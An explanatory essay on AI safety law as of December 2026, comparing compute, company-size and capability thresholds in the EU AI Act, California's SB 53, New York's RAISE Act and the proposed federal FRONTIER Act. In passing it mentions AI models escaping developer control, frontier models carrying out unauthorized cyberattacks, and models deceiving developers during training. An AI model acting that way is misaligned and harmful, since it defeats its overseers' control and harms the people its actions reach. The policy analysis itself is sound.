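# Limits on AI safety regulators: thresholds, jurisdiction and expiry clauses

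## What a limited mandate is

A regulator's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law gives it. An aviation authority may ground an aircraft but has no power over trains, and a food inspector who notices faulty wiring in a restaurant kitchen can usually only report it to someone else. Such limits are common, and legislatures write them to avoid regulating harmless conduct and often because a broader law would not pass.

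Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have enacted mandates over the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that use the most computing power. A federal bill is before Congress. Both narrow and broad mandates have drawbacks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that the risks lawmakers choose to address determine both how they protect citizens and how heavily they burden companies.

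A narrow mandate may widen over time. The legislature can amend it, the regulator can read it broadly, and a power that lawmakers granted after a known accident may end up covering hypothetical dangers. AI is a hard case because much of the new law is meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened.

### Six questions

The answers to six questions set the limits of any mandate: whom it covers, which harms count, where it applies, what the regulator may order, how long it lasts, and who may change these limits. The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026) answers all six. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

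A company comes under the bill once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its duties grow heavier as its revenue and AI spending rise. The bill covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by one of the listed routes, such as helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The bill does not cover a model's discrimination against job applicants.

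Limits on where a regulator can act concern both territory and level of government. The bill covers companies that operate "in interstate or foreign commerce", the usual wording for Congress's power over trade. The level of government matters because a federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption.

A regulator's powers can range from requiring a company to publish information to ordering it to stop an activity. The FRONTIER Act includes both, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

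A regulator's emergency orders can expire while its power to issue new ones continues. Under the bill, a provisional emergency order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the sponsors' summary lists no date on which the power itself ends.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the size thresholds by regulation, but lowering them would take an act of Congress.

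That last point depends on the kind of legal instrument, and in the United States three kinds matter most:

- A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs (or that Congress passes again over his veto), and only another statute can amend or repeal it, though a court can strike it down.
- An agency rule, or regulation, is binding text that an agency writes under a power some statute gave it, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments, and the agency can withdraw it by the same procedure.
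- An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, which he signs alone and which he or any successor can revoke just as easily.

In EU terminology, the AI Act is a "regulation", but it is a statute in the sense above and binds directly in every member state.

The dispute over state AI laws illustrates the difference. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override state AI laws where they conflict. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, director of the Electronic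 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and his group holds that the FTC has none either.

### Four routes of expansion

Suppose a country founds a Model Safety Office. Its statute covers companies that spend more than a billion dollars a year on training AI models. The Office deals only with the risk that these models will help people make or use biological weapons. It can demand written reports and nothing else, and it closes after five years.

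The legislature could apply the mandate to more parties by cutting the spending test to fifty million dollars, so that a university spin-off has to file reports too. It could add harms, so that the same few companies answer for election fraud as well as weapons. It could grant stronger powers after a run of late reports, by letting the Office order a company to withdraw a model. It could also extend the mandate for five more years with a one-line amendment, because nobody wants to be responsible for closing the Office in its fifth year.

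Mandate expansion is growth by any of these routes beyond the mandate's original purpose. The term is neutral, since an Office that gains the power to withdraw models may have needed it from the start. A mandate can also reach more parties without being amended. If training costs rise across the industry, more companies will cross the billion-dollar threshold.

Lawmakers also narrow existing mandates. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement built around notices. According to Broadband Breakfast, Butler's group complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

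### Three grades of risk

An observed risk has already led to harm or incidents. A foreseeable risk has not yet caused harm, but there is evidence for it from tests, trends or a known causal route. A merely possible risk is supported only by argument.

The invented Office's single concern could fall under any of these categories. The risk is observed if police establish that a group made a toxin with a model's help. It is foreseeable if no such case exists, but a controlled trial shows that novices with the model get further in the laboratory than novices without it. It is merely possible if someone reasons that a future model might design a pathogen of a kind no biologist has thought of, but has no case or trial to point to.

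The grade therefore describes the evidence for a risk, not how bad the harm would be, and it can change as soon as someone publishes a trial. It also depends on how precisely the risk is stated. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) recounts unauthorized cyberattacks that frontier models have already carried out, so unauthorized intrusion by AI is an observed risk. Whether those intrusions also count as evidence for an attack that kills fifty people is a separate question.

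The FRONTIER Act includes "foreseeable" in its definition of catastrophic risk but does not define the word, so officials and courts would have to decide what it means there.

### The laws in December 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Much of it concerns high-risk uses of AI, but a separate set of rules applies to general-purpose models. According to CSIS, the provider of a model trained with at least 10^23 operations must produce technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply at 10^25 operations, or when the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, designates a smaller model. Models in this group pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. The Act states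 these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. The Code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the US frontier laws leave out. CSIS concluded that no US state law in force or pending in June 2026 covered as many models, risks or kinds of harm.

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that included a "kill switch" provision for shutting models down and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers. Wiener then introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as transparency without pre-approval. The law concerns models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its central duty requires developers with more than $500 million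 in annual revenue to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and update it every year. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) notes that the law has been in effect since January.

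New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Its final text has the same size tests as SB 53. Earlier versions also included a duty to use outside evaluators and a set of whistleblower protections, but these were dropped. Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI labs, Trahan writes. According to CSIS, the heaviest state proposals failed, while the ones close to existing industry practice became law. States may restore some of the requirements they dropped. California will soon certify independent evaluators, according to Trahan, and New York's governor wants to build on RAISE.

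The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before anyone introduces it. This one covered teacher training and research funding as well as the largest models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, its first title would have displaced state laws on how companies build AI models. The frontier rules came mostly from the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper.

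The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. It went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's survey.

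Trahan is now rewriting it. She released a summary of a new version on November 19, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill would stop states from adding obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The new version would displace only weaker state laws. By Trahan's account, it would also make developers report near misses, give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest labs, and let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. Under the July text, a model can be stopped only if a catastrophic risk is imminent. Her description doesn't mention this condition, though the full text may. No federal mandate exists yet, but the proposed one has grown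 in four months, mostly through stronger powers.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January 2027 they will decide which bills get a hearing. H.R. 9925 lapses when the present Congress ends that month, so someone will have to reintroduce it, in one version or the other. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues write that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes.

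She will face competing bills. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law could include, and no agreement on preemption. Crowell & Moring list the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act among the rivals. That bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. It would allow this only after harm had occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders beforehand.

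The majorities also give Democrats only limited power to pass laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets the minority block a vote by prolonging debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, keeps the veto until January 2029. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the FRONTIER Act among the bipartisan proposals that the 60-vote rule favors, but that advantage applies to the July version. Without Obernolte, Trahan would have a stronger bill but would probably find it harder to win over four Republicans. National Law Review warns that many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and in the meantime companies will likely keep using state rules as their baseline.

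## Thresholds that decide who is covered

Laws on frontier AI use three kinds of test to determine which developers they cover: how much computation a model takes to train, how large the company is, and what the model can do. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all begin with computation. A developer can work out that figure before training starts, when the model has no abilities to test.

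### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Its training text comes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token the computer makes a forward pass through the model, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, which gives a simple formula:

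C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will enforce the AI Act but do not bind companies. The formula suits large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, developers normally count only the active parameters in P.

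Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13). This is nearly twice the EU threshold of 10^25 but less than a fifth of the US threshold of 10^26. The developer would therefore face the EU's heavier duties but no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In the Commission's examples, Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, training the model above would take about 10 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check this figure without seeing the model.

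The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent with either method, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may actually use 1.17 × 10^25 and exceed the 10^25 threshold without knowing it. Providers must make the estimate before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

### What goes into the count

The formula covers a single training run, but developers do a good deal of computing before and after it. They may generate synthetic data, training material written by a model. After the main run, called pre-training, they fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

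*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main technical defense of such thresholds, recommended counting only pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler noted that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. Lawmakers chose to count more than pre-training. The AI Act includes synthetic data and fine-tuning, and the House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other substantial modification".

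The choice matters more now than in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's compute budget. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, and post-training makes up a fifth of the total. The total is then about 1.13 × 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act would cover this model, but a threshold that counted only pre-training would not.

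Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions to answer when setting a compute threshold, such as whether synthetic data and failed experiments count. The Commission answered several of them eleven days after the paper came out. A provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That last exclusion may become hard to apply if AI agents do the research and find a better training method, because it is unclear whether their compute belongs in the total.

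The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A company could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations and distill it into a small model with 4 × 10^24. The small model would fall below the EU threshold even though much of its ability came from a model well above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce compute rules, lists distillation among the techniques that can keep comparable models under a threshold.

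### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies build on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 1.8 × 10^25 model, that threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations. A firm that uses 2 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning therefore has no obligations as a provider.

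A firm that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model becomes a provider, but it has to document only its own changes and data. Because the original is a systemic-risk model, the firm must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Few modifiers will use that much compute, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pre-training compute.

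Developers often keep the original figure secret. If the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. Oddly, this means a firm that uses 4 × 10^24 operations to modify our example model is covered only if it does not know the original figure.

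The FRONTIER Act's definition adds the original training run to whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It has no one-third rule and does not specify whose original run counts. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. On a literal reading, the second company has trained a frontier model, although it did less than a tenth of the computation.

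A university lab that lightly fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 could have the same problem. The phrase "other substantial modification" suggests that small changes should not count, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for what is substantial. The lab would in any case be too small for the duties that depend on company size, but it might still have to publish a transparency report when it released the fine-tuned model.

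### How a fixed line drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Efficiency could therefore be improving 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. They studied models released up to 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

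The table shows how far the compute needed for one fixed ability would fall from 10^26 operations at two assumed rates. The lower rate is close to the central estimate, and the higher rate is slightly above the top of the range.

| Time elapsed | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
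| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At either rate, developers can almost immediately train a model with the ability the US threshold was meant to catch while using less compute than that threshold. Getting below the EU threshold takes about 25 months at the lower rate and about 15 months at the higher one. If that ability was dangerous at the start, it is still as dangerous when a smaller company can reach it with a tenth of the compute.

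Developers have mostly used these gains to build better models, and they have also kept increasing their compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the past decade. A developer that starts with our 1.8 × 10^25 model and keeps to that pace will cross the US threshold in 13 to 15 months.

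Falling prices also let smaller developers reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the hardware for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions and excluding staff and experiments. They cited an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $35 million in 2026 and $18 million in 2028.

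Kumar and Manning used these trends to forecast how many models will pass the thresholds. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed what share would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They cite estimates that about 30 public models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025, and 2 had passed 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 and 45 to 148 above the US threshold of 10^26.

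Those are 90 percent intervals, and the true number of regulated models could fall outside them. The forecast includes models released only in China, which neither the EU nor the US would regulate, but it misses many obscure models because it relies on a database of notable ones. Even so, each year will probably add more models than the one before.

A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near the most advanced, while missing small models as capable as those that exceeded it a few years earlier. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the less advanced models but also miss more of the capable small ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

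Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering every model whose own run is within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new covered models a year through 2028, which a regulator could use to plan its staffing. But because this threshold depends only on relative size, models with a dangerous ability would no longer be covered once the largest training runs were more than ten times the size of theirs.

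### The 2024 debate over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are connected by a chain of imperfect links. In their account, compute predicts a model's loss, which is its error on text; loss predicts its abilities; and abilities predict risk. Compute also has practical advantages. It is easy to calculate, known in advance and hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute usually ends up with a weaker model. It also tracks cost, so a compute threshold excludes most small firms.

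They wanted regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter. A developer that crosses it should have to notify the government and test its model, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. EU platform law works similarly. An online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, though having that many users does not by itself prove that the platform is harmful.

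The best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker wrote that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that almost no model in use at the time reached either. She also argued that better data and training methods were making small models much stronger. For example, Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters.

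That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because compute depends on training data as well as parameters. The Commission's worked examples include a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which took more compute than another with 3.8 billion parameters. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used as much compute or more. Hooker's stronger argument is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. If she is right, there is no sound way to choose a threshold. A high one would be "decorative", in her word, and a low one would cover more models than the regulator could handle.

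She recommended a threshold that adjusts each year to the range of models released, together with an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler, who replied to an early version of her essay, thought she had misjudged what compute thresholds were for. All three regard compute as a poor basis for deciding what a developer must do, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for deciding which developers to examine.

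Heim and Koessler's answer depended partly on a prediction that any weakening of the link between compute and ability would be gradual. They knew that improvements after pre-training could have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more compute, but thought these were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it gets more inference-time compute, the computation it uses to answer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in a lecture that the effect was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both.

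According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), performance tends to level off as inference computation increases, and getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Brown's figure therefore does not mean that enough computation can turn any old model into a frontier model. A model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Still, the paper concludes that inference threatens the whole threshold strategy, because users could bring a model trained below the threshold up to the level of models above it.

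Adding inference to the count would be complicated because a model's training compute is fixed, but its inference compute depends on how each person uses it. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a homework question and above it when it spends a week looking for software flaws. The EU count stops at deployment, and the FRONTIER Act mentions only training and modification.

Hooker warned in July 2024 that the thresholds would miss compute used for inference, and her warning has so far been borne out. The thresholds still work for the most expensive models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike compute thresholds, concede that the most powerful new models will probably exceed any threshold set today. The thresholds work less well for smaller models that reason well, cost little to run and can be used in large numbers.

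### SB 1047 and small specialized models

California's legislators had already faced both problems in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to cover the generation after GPT-4. As first introduced, the bill would also have covered models that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This clause addressed drift, because a model that reached the same ability in 2026 with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would still have been covered.

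The clause also made coverage harder to predict. A developer would have had to forecast its model's test scores before training, and as efficiency improved, smaller and smaller companies would have had to do the same. Legislators removed the clause during the session and added a cost threshold, so the final bill covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute.

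This eased the fear that falling prices would bring start-ups into coverage, but it made the drift worse. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price halves every 2.1 years, the same sum buys 2.9 × 10^26 after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years. The effective compute threshold would have risen each year while the compute needed for a given ability fell.

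Newsom objected in his veto message that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and is open to the same objection, though the flaw does less harm in a law that mainly requires companies to publish and report.

President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Biological design tools use about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories. There is also less evidence that more compute makes these tools more capable, and the quality of their data matters more.

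The current laws leave out such tools for a different reason. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have a similar limit. A model that only designs proteins would fall outside both sets of rules, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

### Entity thresholds

An entity threshold applies to the company, as SB 53's revenue test does. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers, each based on both revenue and spending on AI development, including training, security and evaluation. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

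These sums cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer's tier determines how closely others check its work. A large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with it. A very large developer must also have a government-licensed organization judge whether the framework is adequate.

A hypothetical research lab has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Over the past three years, it has taken in $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI. The last row of the table uses the sample wording that Ball and Ramakrishnan offer to legislators.

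| Rule | Size test | Result for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than $500 million in revenue a year | Too small for the framework duty; must still report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Not covered |
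| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion in AI research and development in a calendar year | Covered only if it spent most of the money in one year |

Frontier labs can spend for years before they sell much, so a revenue test alone misses some of the companies that are most important for a safety law to cover. The FRONTIER Act's spending test only partly corrects this, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large. A lab that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not count as large, so it would owe only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

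Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the company the main trigger for regulation. They think AI is closer to banking than to pharmaceuticals, because the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug stays the same once it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail.

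Some risks also have little to do with any particular model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. A law that applies to the company can cover all of these risks. Lawmakers also don't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, since the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is building.

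Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, bankruptcy and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's rule on affiliates similarly treats related companies as one.

They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to another objection. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, many companies well behind the frontier will have them, and a billion-dollar test will miss nearly all of those companies. The authors argue that the leading developers will need special oversight even then, which is plausible but leaves the cheaper models unregulated.

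Another difficulty is that their sample wording counts only spending on models meant to reason at or above the level of "typical human cognition". A large technology company would have to decide which of its many AI projects have that aim, and it would have good reason to count few of them. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting all AI development spending.

The bill is a hybrid because its size tests apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this kind of design as a possible intermediate step, but it keeps the main weakness of compute thresholds. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but trained every model with just under 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the bill.

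### Capability thresholds

The most direct approach would be to regulate models that can do dangerous things, such as giving novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Few statutes rely on a capability test alone, because a legislature would have to decide who runs the test, when, and how much to trust the result.

The developer knows the model best and has the easiest access to it, but it would have a reason not to test the model if a bad result brought the company under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive "quite perverse", since governments and the public still depend on the labs' own research to learn what these systems can do. Outside testers would not have this incentive, but someone would first have to decide which models to send them.

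A full capability test needs a finished model, but some precautions have to be in place earlier, such as security against theft of the model during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. Heim and Koessler ruled out capability tests as a first filter because of this timing problem.

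Test results also depend on how hard evaluators try to bring out a model's abilities. Fine-tuning and added tools can reveal abilities that a basic test misses, so Heim and Koessler want evaluators to use such methods before judging a model. Running time matters too for reasoning models, which may solve a problem in an hour that they fail to solve in a minute. A statutory test would have to fix these conditions, and a developer might then tune its model to score just below the threshold without making it much safer.

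The AI Act comes closest to a capability threshold. Its formal standard is "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. A provider can contest the presumption with benchmark results and other evidence, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet all the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot seek an exemption by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe.

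The Commission expects this standard to rise as the best models improve, so more models above the EU threshold could qualify for exemption. Our 1.8 × 10^25 model might have been among the most advanced in 2024, but its provider could now make a good case for exemption. However, a provider may be freed from the duties even though its model can do as much harm as before.

The FRONTIER Act addresses capabilities only after applying its compute and size tests, much as Heim and Koessler proposed. A large developer's framework must name its risk thresholds and explain how the company assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also explain how the company uses a third party to assess the risk of crossing those thresholds. The company chooses the thresholds, within minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set.

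The Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision. If a company found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help a novice build a weapon, the bill would not require the company to tell anyone.

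## Who may change the thresholds

The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025), a survey of state bills. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the Secretary issued that definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after legislators had begun copying the number into bills.

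A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, so someone has to be able to change it. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its threshold but not lower it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission move its threshold in either direction and bring individual models below it under the rules. California leaves the decision to its legislature.

### The FRONTIER Act's raise-only power

Under section 3(f) of the House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending tests. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review these figures, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its reasons. Any increase must go through the usual proposal and public comment process. The new figure takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the agency publishes the final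 rule and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary should also aim for each threshold to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned.

Some of these factors are reasons to raise a threshold. Inflation, for instance, gradually brings smaller companies within a fixed spending test. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower one, because they let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute. The Under Secretary would have to consider this, but could respond only by leaving the threshold where it is.

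The 180-day delay is also odd for a power that can only raise thresholds. Agencies usually delay a rule so that companies can prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold only removes duties. The delay would keep companies covered for six months after the government had decided they no longer needed to be.

If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, a successor could probably return it to 10^26, since an agency can withdraw its own rules. A company that the increase had exempted might sue, arguing that Congress had granted only a power to raise the threshold. Nobody could use the section to lower the threshold below 10^26.

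This design stops the agency from lowering a threshold to cover more companies. Coverage can still grow without any action by the agency, because more developers cross the threshold as they use more compute.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow", but that authority includes two other ways to enlarge the mandate. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, which could increase the duties of companies already covered. The Under Secretary would also write the criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, and broad criteria could put more adapted models over the threshold without any change to the number.

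Trahan's rewrite of the bill may change or remove this section. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her changes include new disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, but they mention no change to the threshold power.

### The Commission's two powers

Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a binding text that amends or supplements the less essential parts of an EU law. The Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting the act, then sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments vote. The AI Act also gives the Commission a separate power over individual models.

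Article 97 gives the Parliament and the Council three months each to object to a change, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, which is 361 of 720, or a qualified majority in the Council. Either institution can also revoke the power to change the thresholds at any time, and that power runs for renewable five-year terms.

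The Commission may use this power to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art". The Act's examples of what might justify a change are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If developers learned to match the most advanced models with 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could lower the threshold to that figure. It could also add benchmarks and other indicators, which would make the test depend less on compute.

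The Commission doesn't have to move the threshold to reach one model. Article 52 lets it designate a model as posing systemic risk after considering the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
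- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

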